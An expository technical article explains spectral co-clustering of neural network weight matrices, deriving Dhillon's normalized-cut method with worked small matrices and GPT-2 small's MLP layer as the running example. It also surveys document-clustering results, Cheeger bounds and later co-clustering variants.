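# Spectral co-clustering of neural network weight matrices: grouping the input and output units of a layer together

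## The weights between two layers as a graph with two sides

Spectral co-clustering groups the rows and columns of a matrix at the same time. It uses the matrix's singular vectors, which are paired patterns across the rows and columns. Dhillon (2001), in *Co-clustering Documents and Words Using Bipartite Spectral Graph Partitioning*, developed the method for tables of words and documents, where a good group contains a set of documents and their typical vocabulary. The weights between two layers of a neural network form the same kind of table. Researchers have also applied the method to trained networks to look for groups of units that connect strongly to one another and weakly to everything else.

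### Units, layers and the weight matrix

A neural network consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each unit in a layer holds one number for a given input, and each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers, adds a constant (its bias) and usually passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. Training sets the weights. For n input units and m output units, the weights form an m × n matrix W, in which the entry $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input unit j to output unit i. Row i therefore contains all the weights into output unit i, and column j all the weights out of input unit j.

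The running case is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Like nearly all current language models it is a transformer, a stack of blocks that each contain an attention part, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position by itself. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, write the MLP in a form that fits the convention above:

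$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_2\,\varphi(W x + b_1) + b_2$$

Here x is the residual stream, a vector of 768 numbers that every part of the model reads from and adds its results to. The MLP input matrix W maps x to 3,072 hidden values, φ acts on each one separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back to 768 numbers. So W is a 3,072 by 768 matrix whose output units are the hidden units of the MLP and whose input units are the coordinates of the residual stream.

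### The bipartite graph and its degrees

To turn W into a graph, draw one node for every output unit and one for every input unit, and join output unit i to input unit j by an edge of strength $A_{ij} = |W_{ij}|$. Edges run only between the two sets of nodes, never within a set, which makes the graph bipartite. GPT-2 small's MLP input matrix gives a graph of 3,840 nodes and 2,359,296 edges. Kunegis (2015), in *Exploiting the Structure of Bipartite Graphs*, writes such a graph as one large square matrix:

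$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & A \\ A^{\top} & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zero blocks stand for the missing edges within each side. All the information sits in the rectangle A.

The two sides can differ in size. Kunegis's example of a lopsided graph is a set of Netflix ratings, with 480,189 users on one side and 17,770 films on the other; in the MLP the ratio is four to one. The sides can also differ in meaning. A hidden unit belongs to one MLP and has its own nonlinear response, while a residual-stream coordinate runs through the whole model and many matrices use it. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) divides a transformer block's matrices into those that read from the stream, such as W, and those that write to it, such as $W_2$. The stream is on the column side of W and the row side of $W_2$.

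In a graph without weights, the degree of a node is the number of its neighbours. In a dense layer, this count is the same for every hidden unit, because each has all 768 coordinates as neighbours. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses sums of absolute weights, so the degree of output unit i is $\sum_j |W_{ij}|$ and that of input unit j is $\sum_i |W_{ij}|$. The degrees on each side sum to the same total, so in the running case the average input unit has four times the degree of the average output unit. This imbalance is one reason co-clustering methods divide each weight by a function of the degrees at its two ends.

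The graph leaves out the biases, the nonlinear function and the data. Any group that a method finds in it therefore describes only how the units are connected, and we need separate evidence to tell whether and how the group affects what the network computes.

### Singular vectors and k-means

Every real matrix, square or not, has a singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits it into a sum of simple patterns:

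$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Each $u_k$ assigns one number to every output unit, and each $v_k$ assigns one number to every input unit. Their product $u_k v_k^{\top}$ is an m by n matrix whose entry at (i, j) is the i-th number of $u_k$ times the j-th number of $v_k$, so every row is a multiple of $v_k^{\top}$. Each such matrix is a pattern with strength $\sigma_k$, the singular value, and the patterns are ordered from strongest to weakest. The vectors $u_k$ all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the vectors $v_k$. A 3,072 by 768 weight matrix is a sum of at most 768 such patterns, each multiplied by its strength.

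The two vectors of a pair are linked by $W v_k = \sigma_k u_k$ and $W^{\top} u_k = \sigma_k v_k$. If the input units carry the pattern $v_k$, the weighted sums at the output units follow the pattern $u_k$. The same holds for the nonnegative matrix A. Kunegis links A's singular pairs to the graph by stacking the two vectors of a pair into one long vector, which is an eigenvector of the large square matrix with eigenvalue $\sigma_k$. Decomposing the rectangular matrix therefore gives the patterns of the whole graph, with a coordinate for every unit on both sides.

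Singular vectors contain continuous values, so a further step has to turn these into groups. This step is usually k-means, which starts with k centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its points and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

### Block-diagonal and checkerboard matrices

scikit-learn's *Biclustering*, the guide to co-clustering in a widely used Python library, describes two arrangements that a method might look for. In block-diagonal structure each row group has exactly one column group as its partner, and the weight outside these pairs is small. In checkerboard structure every combination of a row group and a column group has its own typical weight, and the two sides may have different numbers of groups. Three small matrices of absolute weights, with six output units and four input units each, show the difference:

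```
block-diagonal      checkerboard        unstructured

5 5 1 1             5 5 1 1             5 1 5 1
5 5 1 1             5 5 1 1             1 5 5 1
5 5 1 1             3 3 3 3             5 5 1 5
1 1 5 5             3 3 3 3             1 1 5 5
1 1 5 5             1 1 4 4             5 1 1 5
1 1 5 5             1 1 4 4             1 5 1 1
```

The checkerboard matrix has three row groups and two column groups. The weights in its middle rows are equal across all four inputs, so no pairing of row groups with column groups can place those rows properly.

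The SVD of the block-diagonal matrix is easy to find by hand because every entry is 3 plus or minus 2. The constant 3 is the strongest pattern and reflects only the overall level of the weights. The plus or minus 2 is the other pattern. Its row vector is positive on the upper three rows and negative on the lower three, and its column vector is positive on the left two columns and negative on the right two. These two patterns reproduce the matrix exactly, and k-means on the weaker pattern's row and column vectors recovers both row groups and both column groups. The checkerboard matrix also needs only two patterns, but its row vectors take three levels and its column vectors take two. The unstructured matrix needs four, the maximum for a matrix with four columns.

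Real weight matrices do not arrive in such a tidy order. Here are the block-diagonal and checkerboard matrices again after a shuffle of their rows and columns:

```
block-diagonal,     checkerboard,
shuffled            shuffled

5 1 1 5             1 4 4 1
1 5 5 1             5 1 1 5
5 1 1 5             3 3 3 3
1 5 5 1             5 1 1 5
1 5 5 1             1 4 4 1
5 1 1 5             3 3 3 3
```

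A patient reader can undo the shuffle by hand when the matrix has six rows, but not when it has 3,072. In the SVD, however, the shuffle only reorders the entries of $u_k$ and $v_k$ and leaves every singular value unchanged. scikit-learn's demonstration of its checkerboard algorithm generates a matrix with blocks, shuffles it, and then rearranges it by the groups that the algorithm returns.

The unstructured matrix contains the same twelve 5s and twelve 1s as the block-diagonal one. Unlike shuffling whole rows and columns, scattering the single entries has changed which units connect strongly to which. Some grouping always comes out best, so a method's reporting groups is not enough to show that the matrix has any. If each group must hold three rows and two columns, the best grouping of the unstructured matrix captures 48 of the total weight of 72, or two thirds, while an arbitrary grouping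 captures half on average. The true blocks of the block-diagonal matrix capture 60.

### What a reordering leaves unchanged

The order of the hidden units is arbitrary. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives a short proof. The output of the layers is a sum with one term per hidden unit, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. In matrix form, reordering the units with a permutation matrix P replaces W by PW, $b_1$ by $Pb_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2P^{\top}$. Because φ acts on each hidden unit separately, applying P before φ is the same as applying it after, so $P^{\top}$ cancels P. The number of orderings of 3,072 hidden units has more than 9,000 digits, and all of them give the same function.

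An analyst has less freedom to reorder the columns of W than the rows. Each column corresponds to a coordinate of the residual stream, so reordering the columns preserves the network's function only if the same new order applies everywhere the model uses the stream. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) requires one shared permutation for all weights that touch the residual connections, including the embedding and output layers. *GradMetaNet* (2025) likewise assigns one permutation to the residual stream and a separate one to the MLP's hidden units, and notes that the normalization steps between the blocks are compatible with these permutations.

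In the residual stream, one can rotate all 768 coordinates, not just reorder them, and keep the same function by compensating in every matrix that touches them. This works because, as Theus and colleagues explain, the only nonlinear step along the stream is a normalization that depends on a vector's length and not its direction, at least once they have rewritten the LayerNorm of models like GPT-2 in that form. Such a rotation can hide groups. For the block-diagonal matrix, a suitable rotation of the four inputs turns the upper rows into (6, 4, 0, 0) and the lower rows into (6, −4, 0, 0), so all six rows are identical in absolute value and the blocks disappear.

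Hidden units cannot be rotated this way, because a rotation does not generally commute with φ. The row groups in an MLP input matrix are therefore better justified than the column groups, which hold only for the particular coordinates that training produced.

### Why researchers look for blocks

A block is attractive because someone could study it alone. If GPT-2 small's MLP input matrix split into four equal pairs of groups, each pair would contain 147,456 weights, a sixteenth of the matrix. Filan and colleagues describe the hope of inspecting each module by itself, then combining the findings into an account of the whole. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, add that this is feasible only if the modules interact little.

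Small networks can meet the condition. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) trained a network to compute two formulas at once, one using only the inputs $x_2$ and $x_4$ and the other only $x_1$ and $x_3$. They placed the units in a plane and penalized each connection in proportion to its length and absolute weight. They also swapped units within a layer whenever this shortened the connections, which does not change the function the network computes. The trained network consisted of two parallel parts, one per formula, that were visible when it was drawn. However, the split took a special training penalty, and the task already had two independent halves.

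Evidence from language models also favours weak coupling. OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron reads from or writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that the smallest part of such a model that can do a given task is about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of equal quality. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, confirmed the main results but presented evidence that these small parts do not reflect what the full model computes.

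A group that is separate in its wiring may also have no function of its own. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) describe an ideal modular network as one in which the overall task needs every sub-task, only one group of neurons carries out each sub-task, and no group carries out more than one. Weights alone cannot establish whether a network meets these conditions. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) warns that modularity in the graph-theoretic sense differs in important ways from modularity in the engineering sense. For example, Golechha and colleagues trained networks to have separate groups. These networks solved tasks with smaller circuits, but their groups were no more specialized than those of ordinary networks.

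### Two questions about the method

An analyst can group hidden units without also grouping the inputs. In one-sided clustering, the analyst treats the 768 weights in each row as a description of that hidden unit, groups similar rows, and only then looks up which inputs each group uses. Kunegis objects to methods that first reduce a bipartite graph to one of its sides, because the reduction loses information, such as the separate distribution of degrees on each side. This objection is weaker against clustering whole rows, which keeps every entry of W.

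Network weights can be negative, but graph methods such as the normalized cut, which scores a grouping by how much of each group's edge weight leaves the group, are designed for nonnegative edge weights. The common remedy is to take absolute values, which makes two hidden units that respond in opposite ways to the same inputs look identical. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis therefore cannot distinguish positive from negative associations.

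Scale is a problem because it can be arbitrary. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes a rescaling symmetry in networks that use ReLU, a nonlinear function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, but makes the unit's row in W, and therefore its degree, ten times as large.

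## Co-clustering by normalized cut, step by step

Dhillon was not alone in reducing co-clustering to a singular value decomposition. Zha, He and colleagues (2001), in *Bipartite Graph Partitioning and Data Clustering*, started from the same score in the same year and reached the same singular vectors. The two methods differ mainly in how they turn those vectors into groups. Both need a nonnegative matrix, such as the matrix A of absolute weights. A small matrix makes each step of the derivation easy to check. It has four output units, six input units and two blocks, with weight 4 inside the blocks and 1 outside:

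```
4 4 4 1 1 1
4 4 4 1 1 1
1 1 1 4 4 4
1 1 1 4 4 4
```

Every row has degree 15, every column has degree 10, and the total weight is 60.

### The normalized cut

A grouping assigns every input and output unit to one of k groups. The simplest score is the cut, the total weight of the edges between different groups. Minimizing the cut alone does not work, because putting every unit in a single group gives a cut of zero. Requiring two non-empty groups helps little. In the small matrix, the minimum cut still misses the blocks, because separating them gives a cut of 12 (twelve edges of weight 1), while splitting off one column gives a cut of only 10.

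Dhillon also considered assigning each row to the column group with which it shares the most weight, then each column to the row group with which it shares the most weight, and repeating the two steps. He rejected this scheme because it typically leads to groups of very unequal size.

The remedy is to divide each group's cut by its volume, the sum of the degrees of all its units on both sides:

$$\mathrm{Ncut}(G_1,\dots,G_k)=\sum_{g=1}^{k}\frac{\mathrm{cut}(G_g)}{\mathrm{vol}(G_g)}$$

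Here $\mathrm{cut}(G_g)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave group g. An edge inside the group adds its weight to the group's volume twice, once at each end, and an edge that leaves the group adds it once. Each block of the small matrix has two rows of degree 15 and three columns of degree 10, so its volume is 60, and the normalized cut is 12/60 + 12/60 = 0.4. Splitting off one column now gives 10/10 + 10/110, or about 1.09, which is much worse than splitting the matrix into its two blocks.

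The score is 0 when no weight crosses between groups, and it cannot exceed k. If the weight is spread evenly over the matrix and the k groups are equal in size, 1/k of each group's weight stays inside the group and the score is k − 1. Hod and colleagues multiply the sum by one half and Filan and colleagues do not, so their published values differ by a factor of two for the same grouping.

The denominator does not rule out small groups, because a few units with almost no edges to the rest have a cut that is tiny even relative to their own tiny volume. Filan and colleagues found this in some of the networks they trained with a penalty on squared weights. The normalized cut was near zero because a few neurons were effectively disconnected. They retrained those networks because the score no longer described most of the units.

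### From groups to an eigenvalue problem

There are $2^{3839}-1$ ways to split the 3,840 units of GPT-2 small's MLP input matrix into two groups. Finding the best split is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all such problems quickly. Spectral methods solve an easier problem, in which units take continuous values instead of group labels.

Give output unit i a number $p_i$ and input unit j a number $q_j$. For a split into groups with volumes $\mathrm{vol}_1$ and $\mathrm{vol}_2$, let every unit in group 1 have the value $\sqrt{\mathrm{vol}_2/\mathrm{vol}_1}$ and every unit in group 2 the value $-\sqrt{\mathrm{vol}_1/\mathrm{vol}_2}$. Write $d_i$ for the degree of output unit i and $d'_j$ for that of input unit j. Dhillon shows that the normalized cut then equals a ratio:

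$$\mathrm{Ncut}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}(p_i-q_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i p_i^2+\sum_j d'_j q_j^2}$$

An edge inside a group joins two units with equal values, so it adds nothing to the numerator. Each crossing edge adds its weight times the squared difference between the two groups' values. In the small matrix the volumes are equal, so the values are +1 and −1. The numerator is 12 × 2² = 48 and the denominator is 4 × 15 + 6 × 10 = 120, so the ratio is again 0.4. The degree-weighted sum of the values is also zero, that is, $\sum_i d_i p_i+\sum_j d'_j q_j=0$.

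The relaxation keeps this balance condition but lets the p's and q's take any values. Let D and D′ be the diagonal matrices of row and column degrees. A standard result of linear algebra is that the ratio is smallest at a solution of

$$Dp-Aq=\lambda Dp,\qquad D'q-A^{\top}p=\lambda D'q$$

and that λ is the value of the ratio there. The smallest λ is 0, where all the p's and q's are equal, but the balance condition excludes that solution. The answer is therefore the second-smallest value, $\lambda_2$. Since every actual split is one of the candidates in the easier problem, no split into two groups can have a normalized cut below $\lambda_2$.

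### From the eigenvalue problem to the SVD

Substitute $u=D^{1/2}p$ and $v=D'^{1/2}q$, so that each unit's value is multiplied by the square root of its degree. Dividing the two equations by the same square roots gives

$$\hat A v=(1-\lambda)u,\qquad \hat A^{\top}u=(1-\lambda)v,\qquad \hat A_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_i d'_j}}$$

These equations define the singular vectors of the normalized matrix $\hat A$, with singular value σ = 1 − λ, so the second-smallest eigenvalue corresponds to the second-largest singular value. This step requires every unit to have at least one nonzero weight, because a degree of zero would cause division by zero.

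Using $\hat A$ is more practical because it is smaller. For GPT-2 small's layer, it has 2.4 million entries, while the square matrix has 14.7 million. The extra eigenvalues of the square matrix do not help with grouping. Each singular value σ also produces an eigenvalue 1 + σ, whose eigenvector has the signs of the input units reversed, and the 2,304 hidden units beyond the 768 inputs add eigenvalues of exactly 1.

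Zha and colleagues prove that the largest singular value of $\hat A$ is always 1, and that the first pair of singular vectors has $u_i$ proportional to $\sqrt{d_i}$ and $v_j$ proportional to $\sqrt{d'_j}$. These entries reflect only how strongly each unit connects overall. Dividing them by the square roots of the degrees gives every unit the same value, so this pair cannot separate the units into clusters.

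Removing the first pair shows what the later ones measure. With T for the total weight, the remainder has the entries

$$\hat A_{ij}-\frac{\sqrt{d_i d'_j}}{T}=\frac{A_{ij}-d_i d'_j/T}{\sqrt{d_i d'_j}}$$

The term $d_i d'_j/T$ is the weight expected between two units from their degrees alone, so the second singular pair is the strongest pattern of departure from it. Zha and colleagues point out that correspondence analysis, an older statistical method for tables of counts, decomposes the same matrix but starts from a different principle.

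In the small matrix, $\hat A$ has entries $4/\sqrt{150}\approx 0.327$ inside the blocks and $1/\sqrt{150}\approx 0.082$ outside. Its second singular vectors are $u_2=(1,1,-1,-1)/2$ and $v_2=(1,1,1,-1,-1,-1)/\sqrt6$. Multiplying the first row of $\hat A$ by $v_2$ gives $(12-3)/30=0.3$, which is 0.6 times the first entry of $u_2$. So $\sigma_2=0.6$ and $\lambda_2=0.4$, the same as the normalized cut of the two blocks. No split can have a normalized cut below $\lambda_2$, so none of the 511 possible splits of the ten units is better than this one.

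### How many singular vectors for k groups

One vector with a positive and a negative level can separate two groups. Two such vectors have four combinations of signs, and ℓ vectors have $2^{\ell}$. Dhillon therefore uses $\ell=\lceil\log_2 k\rceil$ pairs of singular vectors after the first, where the brackets mean rounding up. This choice is based on the unproven observation that these vectors often contain enough information to tell k groups apart.

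For k groups, the relaxation uses the k − 1 pairs of singular vectors after the first, and the sum of $1-\sigma_g$ for g from 2 to k is a lower bound on the normalized cut. Filan and colleagues follow this version, with k = 12 groups and 12 eigenvectors, one of which is the constant vector if the graph is connected. Dhillon's rule would use 4 pairs for 12 groups instead of 11.

For two or three groups the counts agree. From four groups on, the shorter list can fail. Take four blocks of equal size with weight 4 inside and 1 outside. The second, third and fourth singular values are all 3/7, and when singular values tie, the SVD may return any perpendicular set of vectors that spans the same space. Here are the levels on the four groups in two equally valid sets:

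| Vector | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| $u_2$ | + + − − | + + − − |
| $u_3$ | + − + − | 0 0 + − |
| $u_4$ | + − − + | + − 0 0 |

Two vectors suffice in the first set, because each of the four groups has a different combination of signs in $u_2$ and $u_3$. In the second set, the first two groups have identical values in $u_2$ and $u_3$, and only the omitted $u_4$ separates them. Real matrices rarely have exactly equal singular values, but when the singular values are close, small irregularities in the weights determine which vectors come first.

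Macgregor and Sun (2022), in *A Tighter Analysis of Spectral Clustering, and Beyond*, prove that using fewer than k eigenvectors can also give a better grouping when the connections between groups form a pattern in which some pairs of groups are much closer than others. They divided one photograph into 6 segments and another into 45, and compared the results with human segmentations using the Rand index, the share of point pairs on which two groupings agree. Using 3 eigenvectors instead of 6 raised the index from 0.78 to 0.83 on the first photograph, and using 7 instead of 45 raised it from 0.80 to 0.92 on the second. The four equal blocks above have no such pattern, since every pair of groups is equally far apart.

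An analyst of a weight matrix does not know in advance which case applies, so it makes sense to try several numbers of vectors. scikit-learn's implementation does not offer that choice. Its source file, Eren's *Spectral biclustering algorithms*, fixes the number at $1+\lceil\log_2 k\rceil$ and discards the first pair. The `n_svd_vecs` setting affects only how the library computes the decomposition.

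### One k-means for rows and columns

The singular vectors give every unit ℓ coordinates. Before grouping, Dhillon divides each unit's coordinates by the square root of its degree, which turns u and v back into p and q, and stacks both sides into one table with m + n rows:

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}D^{-1/2}U\\ D'^{-1/2}V\end{pmatrix}$$

U and V hold the chosen left and right singular vectors as columns. A single run of k-means groups the rows of Z, which has one row per unit. The first m labels belong to the output units and the remaining n to the input units. Output and input units with the same label form one co-cluster.

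The division makes the two sides comparable. In the small matrix, the entries of $u_2$ are ±0.5 and those of $v_2$ are ±0.408, because both vectors have length one but different numbers of entries. Dividing by $\sqrt{15}$ and $\sqrt{10}$ gives ±0.129 on both sides. This puts the two upper rows and the three left columns at the same point, so k-means has only two distinct points to separate. Without the division, the entries for GPT-2 small's layer would be about twice as large for the input units as for the hidden units, because there are fewer input units.

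A further equation explains why rows end up near their own columns:

$$p_i=\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_j\frac{A_{ij}}{d_i}\,q_j$$

Each output unit's coordinate is the weighted average of its input units' coordinates, multiplied by 1/σ. The same equation gives each input unit's coordinate from those of its output units. A unit that connects equally to two groups therefore has a coordinate between theirs. Zha and colleagues built a test matrix with two blocks and some dense rows and columns that connected to both. When they sorted the matrix by these coordinates, the dense rows and columns gathered at the boundary between the blocks. k-means must still assign each of them to one cluster.

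Joint k-means can produce a group with members on only one side. The usage example on scikit-learn's reference page for *sklearn.cluster.SpectralCoclustering* divides a matrix with six rows and two columns into two groups. One group contains both columns and four rows, and the other contains two rows and no columns. In that matrix $\sigma_2$ is only about 0.28, so the stretch is large, and the two rows that depend most on the first column move far beyond it. A weight matrix with weak blocks has the same problem. Unequal sides cause another problem. GPT-2 small's layer has four hidden units for every input unit, so the hidden units largely determine where k-means places its centres.

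Zha and colleagues use thresholds instead of k-means. They choose one threshold for the p's and one for the q's, and pair the rows above their threshold with the columns above theirs. This pairing is reliable because an SVD can reverse the signs of $u_2$ and $v_2$ only together. Each threshold is either zero or whichever of several equally spaced values gives the lowest normalized cut. To get more than two groups, they repeat the procedure inside each part.

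### What goes wrong with two separate runs

Running k-means separately on the output units and the input units doesn't show which output group goes with which input group. The labels of a k-means run are arbitrary, so row group 1 need not correspond to column group 1. Suppose the two runs on the small matrix both find the correct groups but number them in opposite orders. An analyst who pairs groups with the same number computes an in-group share of 12/60, or 0.2, when the true value is 48/60, or 0.8.

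The repair is to build a k by k table of the total weight between each row group and each column group, and choose the one-to-one pairing with the largest sum. For the mislabelled groups the table is

$$\begin{pmatrix}6&24\\24&6\end{pmatrix}$$

and the best pairing takes the two entries of 24. With twelve groups there are 479 million possible pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows only with the cube of k. scikit-learn solves the same kind of matching problem, with a related algorithm, when it compares the groups that a method found with the known groups of an artificial matrix.

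Clustering the two sides of a graph in separate runs is useful when their groups need not correspond one to one, because pairing them would then be wrong. Zhou and Amini (2018), in *Analysis of spectral clustering algorithms for community detection*, study random bipartite graphs of this kind, whose edge probabilities form a checkerboard. They cluster each side separately and measure error using the relabelling that gives the fewest errors.

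### When the relaxation is not exact

In the small matrix, all units of a group have the same degree and the same pattern of weights, so the best continuous solution takes just two values. For most matrices it takes more than two. One example is the earlier 6 by 4 checkerboard matrix, with two rows each of (5, 5, 1, 1), (3, 3, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 4, 4). Its second singular value is about 0.510, so no split into two groups can score below 0.490. The best split scores 0.590. It puts one of the two identical middle rows in each group because that makes the volumes more equal.

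The spectral method cannot find this split because it gives identical rows identical coordinates. If we scale the coordinates so that the left columns are at 8 and the right columns at −9, the rows are at about 10.1, −1.0 and −11.0. k-means then groups both middle rows with the lower ones, which gives a score of 0.596. That is close to the best score, and keeping identical units together is arguably the better answer. The example also shows that $\lambda_2$ can be well below the score of any actual grouping.

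Cheeger's inequality limits how large the difference can be. Let ρ(k) be the smallest s for which some grouping into k groups has no group that loses more than a share s of its volume. *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities* extended the classical two-group result to k groups: *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities* (2011) is the source of the version that Macgregor and Sun use,

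$$\frac{\lambda_k}{2}\le\rho(k)\le O(k^3)\sqrt{\lambda_k}$$

where O(k³) stands for a constant times k³ at most. For two groups the upper bound is $\sqrt{2\lambda_2}$. In the 4 by 6 matrix the inequality places ρ(2) between 0.2 and 0.89, and the true value is 0.2. Once $\sigma_2$ falls to 0.5 or below, the upper bound is at least 1 and says nothing, because no group can lose more than all of its weight.

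The bound tightens when only a few singular values are large. *Improved Cheeger's Inequality* (2013) replaces the square root with a constant times $l\,\lambda_2/\sqrt{\lambda_l}$ for any later eigenvalue $\lambda_l$. If a matrix has two clear blocks and little other structure, $\lambda_3$ is close to 1 and the bound becomes proportional to $\lambda_2$.

These inequalities concern the score of a grouping, but an analyst also wants to know whether the units are in the right groups. For k groups of roughly equal volume, Macgregor and Sun prove a bound on the volume of misplaced units, provided that $\lambda_{k+1}/\rho(k)$ is at least 2,176 times a factor greater than one. The relevant eigenvalues of a bipartite graph are at most 1, so ρ(k) must be below 1/2,176, and every group must keep more than 99.95% of its volume. The theorem explains why the method works on nearly disconnected graphs,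 but a dense layer would meet the condition only if its blocks were almost completely separate. A grouping can still be correct when the condition fails. In the 4 by 6 matrix, the ratio is only 5 and the method makes no errors.

### Documents and words

Dhillon tested the method on three collections of abstracts: 1,033 from medicine (Medline), 1,460 from information retrieval (Cisi) and 1,400 from aeronautics (Cranfield). After removing very rare and very common words, Dhillon had a table of 4,303 words by 3,893 documents in which about 1% of the entries were nonzero. The algorithm received no labels. With k = 3 and two singular pairs, it produced these groups, according to the technical report version of the paper:

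| Group | Medline | Cisi | Cranfield | Some of the words with most weight in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 966 | 0 | 0 | patients, cells, blood, hormone |
| 2 | 66 | 1,458 | 15 | library, retrieval, scientific, indexing |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1,385 | boundary, layer, supersonic, wing |

The method put 84 documents, or 2.2%, in the wrong group. It did about as well on mixtures of two collections, with 7 errors among 2,433 documents for medicine and aeronautics, 63 among 2,493 for medicine and information retrieval, and 15 among 2,860 for information retrieval and aeronautics. Restoring every word, including ones like "the" and "of", raised the first two counts to 19 and 108 and lowered the third to 9. The method also worked on small samples, misplacing one document when given ten from each collection. Dhillon reports poorer results with other ways of normalizing the table.

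A harder test used 2,340 news articles in six categories. More than half of the articles were about entertainment, and only 60 were about technology. Dhillon concedes that the original categories are difficult to recover from the result. Entertainment was the largest category in three of the six groups, and no group consisted mainly of politics or technology articles. Uneven category sizes may explain the failure, because a score that favours groups of equal volume tends to divide large categories and merge small ones. Another possible cause is that Dhillon's rule used only three vectors, whereas the full relaxation uses five. The two numbers differed only in this test, because it was the only one with more than three groups.

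Only the documents had known categories, so Dhillon could count errors in the document groups but had to judge the word groups by reading them. In these tests, Dhillon also did not run a method that groups only documents on the same tables.

Zha and colleagues did make that comparison, on articles from internet newsgroups. They drew 100 random samples for each mixture and compared their method with k-means on the documents and with principal direction divisive partitioning, which splits the documents by their main direction of variation. The figures are mean accuracies in percent:

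| Newsgroups | Articles from each | Joint grouping | Principal direction | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism and graphics | 50 and 50 | 92.1 | 91.9 | 76.9 |
| Atheism and graphics | 50 and 200 | 82.8 | 70.4 | 69.2 |
| Baseball and hockey | 50 and 50 | 74.6 | 73.4 | 61.6 |
| Baseball and hockey | 50 and 200 | 57.6 | 56.6 | 60.8 |

On balanced mixtures, the one-sided method that also uses a singular vector does nearly as well as joint grouping. On the uneven mixture of atheism and graphics, the joint method is clearly better, but putting all 250 articles in a single group would be right for 80% of them. The large advantage over k-means therefore seems to come mostly from using singular vectors, and less from grouping the words too. However, the methods also weighted and normalized the word counts differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate either cause.

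### Variants that avoid the k-means step

k-means minimizes distances between points, not the normalized cut, and its result depends on where its centres start. Several later methods try to obtain the groups directly. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning A Structured Optimal Bipartite Graph for Co-Clustering*, look for a new nonnegative matrix that is as close as possible to A but whose graph consists of exactly k disconnected parts. The parts are the groups, so nothing remains to be clustered.

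The condition can be written as a constraint on the rank of the graph's Laplacian, which is the diagonal matrix of degrees minus the matrix of edge weights. The Laplacian has one zero eigenvalue for each disconnected part of the graph, so a graph with m + n units and k parts has a Laplacian of rank m + n − k. Nie and colleagues enforce this rank by penalizing the k smallest eigenvalues, and their method alternates between updating the singular vectors and updating the matrix.

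The paper appeared at NeurIPS (2017), which also published its reviews. One reviewer noted that the procedure is not guaranteed to reach the best solution, and asked why it was so much more accurate than Dhillon's method when the two strategies were similar. Another recommended rejection, partly because the experiments did not show how the results depended on the strength of the penalty. *New approach for learning structured graph with Laplacian rank constraint* likewise describes earlier solutions of the rank-constrained problem as heuristic and proposes a solver with theoretical guarantees.

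Xue, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Clustering by Directly Solving Bipartite Spectral Graph Partitioning*, object that computing continuous vectors first and groups afterwards may stray from the original problem. They too learn a graph with a fixed number of disconnected parts, and prove that in a special case their solution is the discrete solution of the original partitioning problem. *One-step Bipartite Graph Cut* (2023) changes the score instead. It divides the cut by the number of units on each side instead of the volume, and adds a third term, the weight inside the group multiplied by

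$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{m_g}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right)^2$$

where $m_g$ and $n_g$ are the numbers of output and input units in group g. This term vanishes only if both numbers are equal. If GPT-2 small's layer had four perfect pairs of groups, each with 768 hidden units and 192 inputs, every unit of weight inside a pair would still add 1/768 to the score. The criterion is thus a poor fit for layers whose sides differ greatly in size.

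Forcing a graph into k disconnected parts also removes many of the weights in a dense layer. With four equal pairs of input and output groups, three quarters of the weights are set to zero. The method returns four blocks even if the discarded weights were large, so an analyst should report how much of the original weight the blocks contain.

### A whole network as one bipartite graph

Filan et al. and Hod et al. applied spectral clustering to a single graph of all the neurons in a network, with edges between neurons in adjacent layers, rather than to one weight matrix at a time. This graph is also bipartite, because every edge joins an odd-numbered layer to an even-numbered one, so grouping its units co-clusters one larger matrix.

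One of Filan and colleagues' networks for classifying handwritten digits shows the arrangement. It has 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 256 units and 10 outputs. Number the layers from 0 to 5 and let $A_l$ hold the absolute weights from layer l − 1 to layer l. With the odd layers as rows and the even layers as columns, the matrix is

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}A_1&A_2^{\top}&0\\0&A_3&A_4^{\top}\\0&0&A_5\end{pmatrix}$$

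The rows are the 522 units in layers 1, 3 and 5, and the columns are the 1,296 units in layers 0, 2 and 4. Every second weight matrix appears transposed, because its output units are on the column side. The zero blocks stand for pairs of layers with no direct connection.

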